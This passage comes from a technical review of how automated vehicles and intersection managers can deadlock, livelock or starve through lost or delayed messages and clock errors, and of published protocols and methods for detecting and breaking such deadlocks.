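| 1.0 | Sends Request 1 | Sends a Confirm for Request 0 |
| 1.1 | Discards the Confirm for Request 0 | Receives Request 1 |
| 2.0 | Sends Request 2 | Sends a Confirm for Request 1 |
| 2.1 | Discards the Confirm for Request 1 | Receives Request 2 |

The pattern then repeats, because each answer takes 1.1 units to arrive and the vehicle sends a new Request after 1 unit. A Request travels for 0.1 units and waits in the inbox for 0.9, and the Confirm takes another 0.1 to return.

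The loop depends on how the two timers line up. A Request waits between 0 and 1 unit in the inbox, and the answer comes too late only if that wait exceeds 0.8. If the timers start at random, this has a one in five chance of happening, so a few test runs could easily miss the fault. In this example, a timeout longer than 1.2 units would prevent the loop. More generally, according to Zheng and colleagues, such a loop can occur if the round trip takes longer than the timeout, or if the time window in the Confirm is shorter than the message delay and so has closed by the time the Confirm arrives.

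### Requests missing from a queue

The early version also lets the manager confirm several vehicles in a lane at once, each with its own time window. Suppose A, B and C are queueing in that order and A is due to arrive at time 10. Their windows could be 10 to 13, 13 to 16 and 16 to 19. If B's Request is lost, the manager gives windows only to A and C. A crosses, but C is stuck behind B, which has no permission to enter. The road stays reserved for C until C's window ends.

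Lu describes the same blocking between a follower with permission and a leader without it, but here a lost message causes it rather than a conflict between routes. The blocking ends if B's next Request gets through and the manager confirms B. If the manager keeps confirming C without B, the lane never moves.

Expiry times on messages, which are meant to keep the manager from using outdated information, can have the same effect. Suppose a Request expires after 1.5 time units. B sends one at time 0, A and C send theirs at time 1, and the manager is busy with other directions until time 2. B's Request has expired by then, so only A and C receive Confirms.

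A vehicle at the front of its lane can also lose its turn this way. If its Request always expires before the manager gets to its lane, the vehicle never receives permission. Zheng and colleagues call this a deadlock, but it is starvation if the other lanes keep moving. The risk depends on how often the vehicle repeats its Request. If it sent one every 8 time units and each lasted 1.5, it would have a valid Request in the inbox less than a fifth of the time.

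### Repairs that depend on a known delay

Zheng and colleagues' final protocol removes the expiry dates. The manager keeps each Request until it sends a Confirm, and only a newer Request from the same vehicle can replace it. The manager confirms followers only together with the vehicle at the front of their lane, and gives them all one window. In the expiry example, A, B and C share a window from 2 to 11 and drive through in queue order.

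Because a vehicle may now use any Confirm whose window it can still meet, its latest Request may no longer be needed. If that Request reaches the manager during the vehicle's window, the manager deletes it. If it arrives after the window, the manager sends another Confirm, which the vehicle ignores because each crossing has its own number.

A lost Request can still hold up the queue. If B's Request is lost, the manager may confirm A and C together, and C will again be stuck behind B. But once A has left, B is at the front, and the manager cannot confirm C again without B. The lane moves again when B's next Request arrives.

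The proof of deadlock freedom has two parts. For road space, a leader never waits for its follower, because the manager does not confirm a follower alone. Two leaders cannot wait for each other either, because the manager never confirms conflicting routes at the same time. For messages, the manager does not wait for a reply to its Confirm. If a vehicle fails to enter, its window ends and the manager moves on. The window ends at

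max(t, tₐ) + D + ng,

where t is the current time, tₐ is the leader's estimated arrival, D is the longest possible message delay, n is the number of vehicles and g is the time each needs to cross. For three vehicles already at the line, with D at 4.1 seconds and g at 2, the window lasts 10.1 seconds. The manager frees the road sooner if they cross sooner, so the allowance for delay costs time mainly when a vehicle doesn't enter.

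Both the proof about messages and the proof of liveness require a known limit D on message delay, including any resending after a loss. Radio can't guarantee such a limit, because every repeat can fail too. A single Confirm that exceeds the limit does little harm, because the vehicle asks again. The vehicle would wait forever only if every Confirm arrived too late or not at all. The vehicle's clock must also agree with the manager's for it to read the window correctly.

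### What delay costs in simulation

Zheng and colleagues simulated a network of nine intersections with 1,200 vehicles. They first set the message delay to zero and compared their protocol with three kinds of traffic light that adapt to queues. The table gives the average travel time, using the best result from any of the lights:

| Arrivals per second, north–south and east–west | Adaptive lights | Zheng and colleagues |
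|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 71.0 s | 61.4 s |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 122.1 s | 91.2 s |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 150.8 s | 121.7 s |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 160.2 s | 145.9 s |

The protocol saved between 9% and 25%. The paper then reports tests with random message delays averaging up to 2 seconds, with a standard deviation equal to the average. D was set to 4.1 seconds and the resend timeout to 8 seconds. No deadlocks or collisions were observed. Travel times changed little while the average delay stayed within half a second, which the paper describes as normal even in very dense traffic. Longer delays slowed the traffic, especially when it was heavy.

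This test could not violate the assumption behind the proof, because the simulator cut any delay above 4.1 seconds to 4.1. At an average delay of 2 seconds, that would have affected about 15% of messages. The test also varied only the delay and dropped no messages. A vehicle whose Request was lost would not send another for 8 seconds, almost twice the assumed limit. The results therefore measure the effect of delays that the protocol allows for.

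Another test delayed messages at just one of the nine intersections by an average of 4 seconds, as an attacker might. In light traffic, the choice of intersection made little difference. In heavier traffic, delays at some intersections slowed the whole network much more than delays at others.

### Why the two sides cannot both be certain

Acknowledging every message does not fully solve the problem of lost messages, because the acknowledgement can be lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Two armies will win only if they attack together, and their generals can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes a time but won't attack without knowing that the second has received the proposal. The second sends a confirmation but cannot know whether it arrived. If the first general acknowledges the confirmation, the first general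 cannot know whether that acknowledgement arrived.

No fixed number of messages can make both generals certain that they will attack together. If some exchange could, there would be a shortest one that works. The sender of its last message cannot tell whether the message arrives, so the sender must act the same way in either case. For the generals to attack together, the receiver must also act the same way without the message. The exchange would therefore work without its last message, which contradicts its being the shortest.

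Cars have an easier task because they don't need to move at the same time. A car can go safely once it has confirmation that the other will wait. Suppose B sends A a message committing to wait, then waits whether or not A receives it. A can go if the message arrives; otherwise both cars wait, which is safe. B still can't be certain that A will go, but this uncertainty causes only delay.

B can also repeat the promise. If each message has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that ten in a row fail is about one in 1,000, and sending ten takes a second. More repeats reduce this chance further but can't bring it to zero.

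### Messages that get through in one direction

Radio may work from one car to another but not back, perhaps because one transmitter is weak or there is interference near one receiver. The effect depends on the default and on which car misses the messages. Suppose A ranks above B, and "wait" means that a car may not go until it has received the other's details:

| What fails | Silence means "go" | Silence means "wait" |
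|---|---|---|
| B receives nothing from A | Both go and may collide | A crosses, but B never learns that it has left |
| A receives nothing from B | A goes and B gives way, as intended | A waits to receive B's details, while B waits for A to cross |

Only the bottom right case is a true deadlock. B has all the information it needs and correctly gives way, but A doesn't know that B has done so. Repeating B's messages helps only if some eventually reach A.

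One-way loss can also leave cars disagreeing about which of them is in charge. In AROW, the cars that have announced themselves choose the last of them to arrive as arbitrator, which assigns the turns. Suppose cars 1, 2 and 3 arrive in that order, and car 1 misses car 3's announcement. Cars 2 and 3 choose car 3, but car 1 chooses car 2 and expects a schedule from it.

AROW restarts if a car crosses out of turn, and after repeated failures the cars cross without its help. Shah and colleagues designed these responses for cars that disobey the schedule, not for cars that never received it. Aoki and Rajkumar likewise assume that V2V negotiation in their recovery protocol is always reliable.

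### Protocols designed for missing messages

The protocol of Savic and colleagues is for two cars, and silence means "brake". Each car sends an ENTER message and expects one from the other. If none arrives, it repeats its own and slows down enough to stop before the area their paths share. Once it has received the other's ENTER, it replies with a heartbeat, a regular status message that here also serves as an acknowledgement. It applies the priority rule only after receiving a heartbeat in return. If car 2 misses one message, the exchange takes five rounds:

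| Round | Car 1 sends | Car 2 sends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ENTER | ENTER | Car 2 misses car 1's message |
| 2 | Heartbeat | ENTER | The repeated ENTER tells car 1 that car 2 missed its message |
| 3 | ENTER | ENTER | Car 2 receives car 1's details |
| 4 | Heartbeat | Heartbeat | Each car has an acknowledgement |
| 5 | – | – | Both apply the priority rule |

The exchange takes 2⌈f/2⌉ + 3 rounds, where f is the most consecutive messages that either car misses and the brackets mean rounding up. That is three rounds with no losses, five with one or two, and seven with three. At ten rounds a second, three consecutive losses add only 0.4 seconds to a crossing that might take 3 seconds.

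If the losses continue, both cars stop. Both expected arrival times are then infinite, and the cars' identification numbers break the tie. This keeps them from both yielding as long as messages eventually arrive, which Savic and colleagues assume. They also assume that each car has received at least one heartbeat beforehand. Without it, a car could not determine whether there was another car to wait for.

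The two generals problem arises again in round 4. Suppose car 1 receives its heartbeat but car 2 doesn't. Car 1 applies the priority rule while car 2 brakes and repeats its ENTER. If the rule puts car 1 first, it crosses safely. But if the rule puts car 2 first, car 1 gives way to car 2, which is braking. Later heartbeats can allow car 2 to continue, but by then its expected arrival is later. Car 2 would have to use the original arrival times to be sure of reaching the same order as car 1. The published examples start with a missed ENTER and do not cover this case.

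Savic and colleagues estimated typical delays using radio measurements from General Motors test cars. Their fitted curves give about 88% reception at 200 metres on open freeways and 77% near obstacles such as tunnels and bridges. The expected delay stayed well below the time needed to cross even with ξ at 0.9, but it grows without limit as ξ approaches 1. The freeway measurements may also overestimate reception at street corners, where buildings can block the signal until the cars are close.

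*Aiding Autonomous Vehicles with Fault-tolerant V2V Communication* (Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou, 2017) extended the method to more cars and added a fallback to sensors. A car that still lacks an acknowledgement repeats both its ENTER message and its own acknowledgement, because the other cars may have missed either one. After more than F failures, it stops transmitting and relies on its sensors. The other cars then receive nothing from it, count their own failures and switch to sensors too.

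Stopping all transmissions is a clever signal because it works even when the radio channel is poor. The other cars might mistake ordinary message losses for this signal, but they would then switch to sensors too, as the protocol is designed to make them do when communication is poor.

The switch can take up to 2F + 2 time slots, during which some cars follow the radio protocol and others use sensors. With F set to 15, the researchers calculate that cars would use radio in at least 95% of cases. The mixed period could then last 3.2 seconds, in which a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 32 metres. The researchers do not specify how cars should settle priority once they rely on sensors, and whether the cars can still deadlock depends on that rule.

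*A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden, 2024) describes a protocol in which all cars work out the same traffic-light cycle from a shared clock, so they don't need to agree by message. A car may go if the cycle permits its move in every situation consistent with what it has sensed and received. Every move gets its turn, so a car without a working transmitter still crosses eventually. With four phases of ten seconds each, a car at the front of its lane would wait at most 30 seconds for its phase to begin.

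Messages let a car go outside its phase in the fixed cycle if it knows that its move is compatible with those of all cars that have precedence. If some messages are missing, the car may be unable to rule out a conflict, and it then waits for its phase, when its turn is guaranteed.

Alpturer and colleagues prove safety and liveness when transmitters fail permanently or drop individual messages. The proofs assume that receivers work, that cars do not break down, and that cars agree on the time. The researchers expect the method to cover faulty receivers too.

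### Asking for priority

*Negotiation Protocol Design for Cooperative Maneuvering of Connected Automated Vehicles* (Deng, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) uses negotiation to save time. It lets a car without the right of way (car 1) ask to go before the car that has it (car 2). Both cars broadcast their position and speed, along with limits on their future speed and acceleration. Car 1 uses these to calculate whether it can clear the conflict zone before car 2 arrives. If it can do so whatever car 2 does, it needs no permission, and if it cannot do so at all, it waits. If the answer depends on what car 2 does, car 1 sends a request. Car 2 accepts or rejects it, and an acceptance includes a time by which car 1 should have left the zone.

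In one example, car 1 is almost stationary 10 metres from the zone, and car 2 is 110 metres away, travelling at 15.1 metres per second. Without communication, both cars had cleared the zone after 13.27 seconds. When the cars shared their status and limits, the time fell to 7.36 seconds, and when they also negotiated, it fell to 6.59 seconds. The 13.27-second result comes from a test drive with human drivers following instructions, and the other two come from simulations based on the same data.

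*Negotiation* (Deng, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much delay a late request causes. In a similar simulation, the cars were clear after 6.43 seconds if negotiation started at 1.3 seconds, and after 9.13 seconds if it started at 3 seconds. Starting 1.7 seconds later therefore delayed them by 2.7 seconds, though they were still clear sooner than without communication, which took 11.7 seconds.

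The simulations do not include lost messages, and Deng and colleagues leave the effect of delay to future work. A lost request should cause little trouble, because car 2 keeps its right of way. A lost acceptance is harder to handle, because car 2 may already be slowing down for car 1 while car 1 is still waiting for an answer. This mutual wait should end at the agreed exit time, because car 2 plans to enter the zone then anyway.

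A late acceptance could be dangerous if car 1 acted on it without checking whether it could still leave by the agreed time. Deng and colleagues set that time to the earliest at which car 1 could leave, and have car 2 enter at the same moment, so even a short delay would make the agreement impossible to keep. Their rule also permits later exit times, up to the latest time at which car 2 could enter. Choosing a later time would allow a message to be repeated but make the crossing slightly slower.

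## Clock errors: vehicles that disagree about who came first

If cars' clocks differ, the cars can get their order of arrival wrong even when every message arrives intact and on time. Aoki and Rajkumar name time-synchronisation error as a possible cause of mutual deference, in which every car at an empty intersection calculates that another has priority. They do not show step by step how this would happen or measure how often it does. The arithmetic suggests that a clock error alone is rarely enough. It tends to make the cars agree on a wrong order, and they block each other only if their rules have another weakness.

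### How vehicles keep the same time

Navigation satellites carry atomic clocks, and a car can set its clock from their signals. Khayatian and colleagues, who synchronise cars this way in the safe-distance design, put the accuracy at ±10 nanoseconds. A car travelling at 10 metres per second moves a ten-thousandth of a millimetre in 10 nanoseconds.

Besides accuracy, *An Experimental Validation of Precise GNSS Time Synchronization in Vehicular Networks* (2020) lists the requirements of precision, meaning how well a clock maintains its accuracy, and availability, meaning whether a car can synchronise whenever it needs to. If a tunnel or a broken antenna cuts off the signal, the car has to rely on its internal clock. Engineers call this holdover, and TimeTools' *What is holdover in time synchronization applications* compares the clock to a flywheel that keeps turning at a constant speed.

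The internal clock drifts slowly. If a quartz clock gains 20 microseconds every second, it will be 2.4 milliseconds fast after two minutes in a tunnel and 72 milliseconds fast after an hour, and it will take almost two days to gain 3 seconds. Errors of whole seconds are therefore more likely to come from faulty software or a false signal. For example, GPS time is 18 seconds ahead of civil time because it leaves out leap seconds, so a car that confused the two would be off by that much. *Performance of EGNSS-based Timing in Various Threat Conditions* (Honkala, Thombre and colleagues, 2019) warns that satellite timing receivers are very susceptible to threats to the signal.

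A car can also get the time from an intersection manager, using the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The car notes when it sends a message (T₁) and when the reply arrives (T₄), and the manager reports when it received the message (T₂) and replied (T₃). The correction to the car's clock is

[(T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₄)] / 2.

Suppose the car's clock is 3 seconds fast and each message takes 0.1 seconds. The car sends at 23.00 by its own clock, the manager receives the message at 20.10 and replies at 20.15, and the reply arrives at 23.25 by the car's clock. The formula gives −3.00 seconds, which is right. The formula assumes that both messages take equally long, so if one takes 0.1 seconds longer than the other, the result will be wrong by 0.05 seconds.

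Cars use the time in three ways at an intersection. They timestamp their arrival so other cars can rank them. They timestamp their position reports so a receiver can calculate how far the sender has moved since. They also check whether a permission to cross is still valid.

### Why a clock error alone leaves one car free to go

Cars that compare the same broadcast arrival times agree on an order even if a clock is wrong. If car A stops at 10.0 seconds but broadcasts 11.0 because its clock is one second fast, and car B stops at 10.5, both put B first.

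Cars that predict each other's movements might seem more likely to disagree, because each uses its own clock to judge how old a message is. Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, with A 20 metres from the intersection and B 22 metres away. Each has just received a message that the other sent 0.1 seconds ago, when it was one metre further back. A's clock is 0.5 seconds ahead of B's:

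| | Calculated by A | Calculated by B |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the other car's message | 0.6 s | −0.4 s |
| Other car's distance when it sent the message | 23 m | 21 m |
| Other car's estimated distance now | 17 m | 25 m |
| Own distance | 20 m | 22 m |
| Car that goes first | B | B |

A overestimates the age of B's message and puts B five metres too far forward. B makes the opposite error and puts A five metres too far back. The resulting order is wrong, but both errors put B ahead, so only A yields.

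The same holds for any fixed clock difference. If A would arrive L seconds before B and A's clock is δ seconds ahead of B's, A predicts B's arrival δ seconds too early, and B predicts A's arrival δ seconds too late. Both therefore calculate that A leads by

L − δ.

Cars A and B are in effect ranked by true arrival time plus clock error, and both put the car with the smaller sum first. The same rule gives any larger group of cars one shared order. Only an exact tie needs another rule.

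The argument assumes that the cars hold constant speeds and compare arrival times. Cars that compare distances can disagree if their speeds differ. Suppose A is 20 metres away at 6 metres per second, B is 24 metres away at 10 metres per second, and A's clock is again 0.5 seconds ahead. A places B five metres too close, at 19 metres, and yields because that is nearer than its own 20. B places A three metres too far away, at 23 metres, but that is still nearer than its own 24, so B yields too. If they compared arrival times instead, both would calculate that B arrives first.

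### What turns a clock error into mutual deference

A clock error can cause deadlock when the right-of-way rule includes a safety margin. Suppose a car goes first only if it expects to arrive at least one second before the other, and the rule does not cover smaller gaps. Car A is actually 1.5 seconds ahead of car B, so it should go first. But if A's clock is one second fast, both cars calculate that A is only 0.5 seconds ahead, and both wait.

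Even with perfect clocks, the cars would block each other whenever they were due within a second of each other. The clock error shifts this two-second band, so that A gets stuck when its true lead is between 0 and 2 seconds. If arrivals are spread evenly, about as many pairs of cars block each other as with perfect clocks, though not the same pairs. Better clocks would therefore do little to reduce these deadlocks, but a tie-breaker for gaps under a second would remove them.

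Out-of-date predictions can act as an unintended margin. Suppose two cars are each 20 metres away at 10 metres per second, so each has a predicted arrival time of 2.00 seconds. Both brake at 3 metres per second squared as a precaution. After 0.2 seconds, each is 18.06 metres away at 9.4 metres per second, and its predicted arrival time is now 2.12 seconds. The latest message from the other car was sent 0.2 seconds earlier and still gives 2.00 seconds, so each car calculates that the other will arrive first and keeps braking.

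A true lead of 0.3 seconds would be enough to settle the order, but if the leading car's clock is 0.3 seconds fast, the lead disappears from the comparison and both cars slow down. Each car could avoid this by comparing the other's prediction with its own prediction from the same moment, instead of its latest one. Khayatian and colleagues' cars compute and broadcast in step every 0.1 seconds, which should have much the same effect.

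The negative age in the table can also lead to deadlock. To B, A's message appears to come from 0.4 seconds in the future. If B's software discards such messages as corrupt or forged, B doesn't get A's details. B's sensors can still detect A, so B waits if it may not go without those details. A receives B's messages normally, calculates that B is first and waits too.

This has the same effect as the one-way radio failure, but repeating the message will not help because the radio is working. A's fast clock makes B reject A's messages and also makes A more likely to put B first, a combination that can produce a deadlock. B could avoid the problem by accepting messages timestamped slightly ahead of its own clock, or by treating a steady stream of them as evidence that one of the clocks is wrong.

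Finally, as with position errors, the cars may rely on different evidence. In the first example, A arrived at 10.0 but broadcast 11.0, and B arrived at 10.5. If A uses the broadcast times while B uses its cameras, which showed A stopping first, each car puts the other first and both wait. If A arrived second and its clock were slow, each could put itself first and both could go.

This last route seems the most plausible on real roads, because automated cars have both radio and sensors, and designers may reasonably prefer a direct observation to another car's report. It also best fits Aoki and Rajkumar's claim, since their cars use radio messages together with their own sensors. All four routes follow from the arithmetic, but none of these papers measures how often any of them occurs.

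Once both cars have stopped, the comparison of their arrival times may stay the same. Stored arrival times stay fixed, and arrival times predicted from speed become infinite for both cars. Correcting the faulty clock may not help unless the car also corrects the arrival time it has already sent.

### Arrivals too close to put in order

Under a rule from Khayatian and colleagues, if two cars' predicted arrival times differ by less than the accuracy of the clocks, the car with the lower identification number goes first. This keeps two cars with identical predictions from both waiting.

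It does less for cars whose predictions differ slightly. If B has the lower number, it goes first unless A is ahead by at least 10 nanoseconds. This moves the boundary between "B first" and "A first" from a lead of zero to a lead of 10 nanoseconds, but does not remove it. If one car calculates that A leads by 9 nanoseconds and the other calculates 11, they will disagree. A wider band would only move the boundary further.

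Clock error also adds little to the uncertainty in these predictions, which divide distance by speed. At 10 metres per second, a position error of 15 centimetres changes the predicted arrival time by 15 milliseconds, more than a million times the clock error.

### A permission that always looks expired

An intersection manager removes the argument about who is first, but a car with a wrong clock may be unable to use the permission it receives. Take the Request and Confirm protocol of Zheng and colleagues. Suppose every permission window lasts 2.5 seconds, messages take 0.1 seconds, and the manager schedules cars once a second. Car A has been waiting at the front of its lane for ten seconds, its clock is 3 seconds fast, and it repeats its Request every half second:

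| True time | A's clock | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20.0 s | 23.0 s | The manager sends a Confirm valid from 20.0 to 22.5 |
| 20.1 s | 23.1 s | A receives it, treats it as expired and sends a Cancel |
| 20.2 s | 23.2 s | The manager receives the Cancel and frees the road |
| 20.5 s | 23.5 s | A sends another Request |
| 21.0 s | 24.0 s | The manager sends a Confirm valid from 21.0 to 23.5 |

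This livelock between A and the manager continues for as long as the clock is wrong.

The cars behind A are stuck, and so are the lanes whose routes conflict with A's, even though the road is empty. The manager begins each round with the front car that arrived earliest, which is A, and then adds only cars that do not conflict with it. Lanes with compatible routes keep moving.

The conflicting lanes are blocked less if A repeats its Request less often. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, cars waited 8 seconds before repeating a Request. With that wait, A's Request would be missing from most rounds, and the manager could let the other lanes go. But the Cancel message is optional, and without it the manager would hold the road for A for 2.5 of every 8 seconds, almost a third of the time. A's own lane would stay blocked either way.

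The published protocol tolerates more clock error than this example suggests, partly by accident. Its window is the longest expected message delay plus crossing time for each car it confirms. If these are 0.5 and 2 seconds, a car on its own gets the 2.5-second window. When a second car arrives behind A to go the same way, the window grows to 4.5 seconds, and A can use it despite its fast clock. The simulations allowed 4.1 seconds for delay, so a clock 3 seconds fast would not have caused the problem.

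A car that receives permission while still approaching can also cross normally, because the manager extends the window to match the arrival time the car reports, which its clock makes 3 seconds too late. The extension disappears once the car has waited at the line for 3 seconds, because the reported time has passed by then. The fault would therefore not show up in a test on an empty road, where cars seldom have to wait.

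A slow clock causes a different problem because, under the printed rules, a car also cancels if it expects to arrive before the window opens. The window opens when the manager sends the Confirm. If the message takes 0.1 seconds to arrive and the clock of a car at the line is 0.2 seconds slow, the window always appears to be 0.1 seconds away, so the car cancels when it would do better to wait.

A slow clock can also be dangerous. Suppose a car is due at 24.0 seconds, but its clock is 3 seconds slow, so it reports an arrival time of 21.0. The manager replies at 20.0 with a window that ends at 23.5. The car enters at 24.0, after the window has closed, because its own clock reads 21.0 and the window still looks open. By then the manager may have given the road to another vehicle.

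The car with the fast clock, A, has enough information to detect the error. The manager sends the Confirm at 21.0, and it arrives when A's clock reads 24.1, so it appears to be 3.1 seconds old. But A sent the Request only 0.6 seconds earlier, and the manager can't have sent the Confirm before A sent the Request. To make this check reliable, the Confirm would have to identify the Request it answers.

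### Crossroads: agreeing on when to act

Clocks can also reduce the effect of message delay. In some designs, the manager sends each car a target speed, which the car adopts as soon as the message arrives. The manager cannot predict exactly when that will be, or where the car will be when it changes speed. Andert, Khayatian and Shrivastava tested this in *Crossroads* with one-tenth-scale cars that had a top speed of 3 metres per second. They allowed for a round trip of up to 150 milliseconds, of which 135 were the manager's computing time. At top speed, a car travels 45 centimetres in 150 milliseconds, so the manager would have to reserve an extra 45 centimetres at each end of a 57-centimetre car.

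In Crossroads, the car notes the time when it measures its position and sends both to the manager. The manager adds the longest expected round-trip delay to that time and tells the car to act at the resulting time. If a car is 3 metres from the intersection when it measures its position, it will change speed 2.55 metres away, whether the reply takes 50 or 150 milliseconds.

This replaces the uncertainty about delay with a much smaller uncertainty about clocks. The model cars set their clocks by NTP, and Andert and colleagues put the error at 1 millisecond, or 3 millimetres of travel at top speed. Control errors added another 75 millimetres. A larger clock error would shift the car's whole trip in the manager's schedule. At 1 metre per second, each half second of error would shift the car's expected position by half a metre.

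They compared Crossroads with a manager that used the extra space, in ten traffic patterns repeated ten times each. The cars' average delay was 1.24 times as long with the extra space as with Crossroads in the heaviest pattern, and 1.08 times as long in the lightest. In a computer simulation, Crossroads' throughput was on average 1.36 times that of the manager with extra space and 1.15 times that of a manager that only accepts or rejects cars' proposals. These averages come from the paper's results section, but its abstract gives higher ones, 1.62 and 1.36.

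Khayatian, Lou and colleagues (2019) developed the successor, *Crossroads+*, which also accounts for the time a car needs to reach its new speed. On similar model cars, they measured a longest round trip of 1.8 seconds, twelve times the earlier figure. At 3.5 metres per second, this would require 6.3 metres of extra space, about eleven car lengths. The difference between the two papers shows how hard it is to settle on the "longest" delay that every such design needs.

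Crossroads+ improved throughput by 15% on average in the model tests. In simulations of a multi-lane intersection, with a speed limit of 22.3 metres per second and a longest round-trip time of 1.1 seconds, the gain was 36% over the manager with extra space and 16% over the one that accepts or rejects proposals. The manager with extra space was a weak baseline because it had to add 24.5 metres per car and could not handle more than 72 cars per lane per hour.

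Both papers measured delay and throughput with working clocks, and neither introduced a clock error to see whether cars collided or blocked each other. Khayatian points out that simulations may not reveal the need to synchronise clocks, since simulated cars can share the simulator's clock.

Crossroads+ includes a safeguard for a car that cannot synchronise its clock. After passing a "sync line" on the approach, the car must set its clock before it may send a request. If it has not done so by the time it reaches a second line, it brakes and stops before the point where it would send the request. The manager has reserved nothing for it, so the conflicting lanes keep moving, unlike in the example of the expired permission. The cars behind it still have to wait until its clock is set, and Khayatian and colleagues leave recovery from communication failures to future work.

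## How vehicles detect and leave a deadlock

Vehicles can leave a deadlock by changing the order in which they cross, or a vehicle stopped in another's path can reverse out of the way.

Good planning makes deadlocks rarer but does not rule them out. *A Traffic Management System for Large and Heterogeneous Vehicles in Narrow Industrial Environments* (Bonetti, Proia and colleagues, 2026) describes a central planner that calculates collision-free movements for a whole fleet of driverless factory vehicles in narrow two-way corridors. The system also has a module that detects and resolves deadlocks, because alarms, safety scanners and manual interventions can stop a vehicle where no stop was planned.

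### Telling a deadlock from an ordinary wait

The simplest detector is a time limit. A car that has waited longer than the limit treats itself as deadlocked. This needs no messages and works whatever the cause, but some ordinary waits are long too. Suppose ordinary waits at an intersection average 5 seconds and follow an exponential distribution, so that a share e^(−T/5) of them last longer than T seconds. If 200 cars an hour have to wait, the false alarms are:

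| Time limit | Ordinary waits that exceed it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 14% | 27 an hour |
| 20 s | 1.8% | about 4 an hour |
| 30 s | 0.25% | one every two hours |

A longer limit also prolongs every real deadlock.

Checking for a cycle of waiting cars reduces false alarms. In Wang and colleagues' CoSafe system, a roadside unit counts a car as stalled if it has stayed below 0.1 metres per second for a set period without a red light or stop sign to explain it. The unit then draws an arrow from each stalled car to every road user whose path overlaps its own. A stopped car's predicted path shrinks to the spot where it stands, so the unit uses the path from just before the stop. If the arrows form a cycle, the unit treats the cars in it as deadlocked.

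Overlapping paths are only a rough guide to which car is waiting for which. Suppose car 1 gives way to car 2, which has stopped for a slow group of pedestrians. Both cars are stalled and their paths overlap, so the unit draws an arrow each way, even though car 2 isn't waiting for car 1. The wait will end by itself once the pedestrians have crossed.

Wang and colleagues tested CoSafe with seven driving systems in simulation. About one in six interventions was unnecessary, and about one in 18 violations had no prior intervention. These figures also cover collisions, missed stop signals and single stalled cars, so they do not give the false-alarm rate for deadlocks. One of the driving systems had 4 deadlocks over 46 routes without CoSafe and 1 with it. When the researchers switched off deadlock and stall detection but kept collision avoidance, the number rose to 9.

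The harm from a false alarm depends on how the vehicles respond. Changing the crossing order unnecessarily usually delays them by a few seconds, but a car that reverses when it didn't need to could back towards a cyclist.

Cars have more ways to avoid a deadlock if they detect it early, because they are still moving and have free road between them. *Deadlock detection, cooperative avoidance and recovery protocol for mixed autonomous vehicles* (2024) reports detecting deadlocks 13 seconds before they occurred, in simulated traffic that included human drivers.

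### Changing the order

Khayatian and colleagues' procedure also checks for deadlocks every tenth of a second while cars are approaching the intersection. It supplements the safe-distance rule, which prevents collisions but can leave every car waiting.

Each car calculates where its own path conflicts with other cars' paths and which car should yield at each conflict. It broadcasts the result as a partial dependency graph, with an arrow from each yielding car to the car it yields to. Each car then combines the partial graphs it has received into one complete graph, so it doesn't have to calculate the other cars' conflicts itself.

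Next, each car runs a depth-first search, which follows the arrows from car to car until they run out or lead back to a car already on the trail. If there is a cycle, the car in it with the earliest average arrival time at its conflict zones becomes the leader, with ties going to the lower identification number. The cars then reverse every arrow that leads out of the leader, so that those it was waiting for now wait for it. They repeat this until no cycle is left.

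The original paper has the cars reverse the arrows that lead into the leader, which would make it wait for everyone. In a longer version from 2024, Khayatian and colleagues corrected this and added an example with three vehicles and three conflict zones. The table gives each vehicle's arrival times:

| Vehicle | Zone 0 | Zone 1 | Zone 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | – | 5 |
| 1 | – | 3 | 11 | 7 |
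| 2 | 12 | – | 5 | 8.5 |

The vehicle due first at each zone has precedence there. Under this rule, vehicle 0 yields to vehicle 1, vehicle 1 to vehicle 2, and vehicle 2 to vehicle 0, which forms a cycle. Vehicle 0 has the earliest average arrival time, so it becomes the leader and vehicle 1 now yields to it. This breaks the cycle, and the order becomes 0, 2, 1.

If there are several cycles, breaking them may take several rounds, but the process always ends because a car that has led cannot be in a cycle again. A new leader waits for no other car, and afterwards it can wait only for cars that became leaders later. The chain of waiting cars that starts from a former leader therefore runs only through more recent leaders and never returns to it.

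The main demonstration uses the four left-turning cars that stop permanently without this procedure. Their average arrival times should be equal, so the procedure should use their identification numbers to break the tie. Reversing one arrow is enough to break the ring. With the procedure, the cars slowed down at first, but all four had returned to 10 metres per second after 7 seconds.

Cars can't change speed instantly, so the same cycle may reappear in the next calculation. Khayatian and colleagues argue that the same car will be chosen as leader again, because it no longer slows down for the others while they slow down for it. The search keeps running in case the leader has to stop and another car must take over.

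### Cycles that would have cleared by themselves

The three-vehicle example also shows how this method can raise a false alarm. If the times are in seconds, vehicle 1 reaches zone 1 at 3 seconds and vehicle 0 arrives there at 8, so vehicle 1 has 5 seconds to clear it. Vehicle 2 has 6 seconds to clear zone 2, and vehicle 0 has 10 seconds to clear zone 0. At any normal speed, all three could drive through without slowing down. Making vehicle 0 the leader instead holds vehicle 1 back for at least 5 seconds.

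The graph shows which car yields to which, but not when or where, so it cannot be used to distinguish cars that will block one another from cars that take turns at different places. The zone-by-zone check by Lin, Hsu and colleagues makes this distinction but requires a larger graph.

### When a new order is not enough

Changing the order in which cars may go works only if the car allowed to go first has free road ahead. Suppose car S has stopped in a zone that car W needs, and S needs a second, empty zone where W has precedence. S should go first, because it can drive into the empty zone, and W can't enter the first zone until S leaves.

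The method of Khayatian and colleagues can choose the wrong car as leader here. It gives a stopped car an arrival time of zero at the zone it occupies, which should favor S. But it calculates the arrival time at any other zone as distance divided by speed, which is infinite for a stationary car, so S's average is infinite too. While W is still moving, its average is finite, so W becomes the leader and S has to wait for a car that it is blocking. Once W has also stopped, both averages are infinite, and the car with the lower identification number leads. If that car is W, S keeps waiting, because each new calculation gives the same result. Estimating arrival times as if a stopped car were accelerating from rest would make S's average finite, so the zero would count in its favor.

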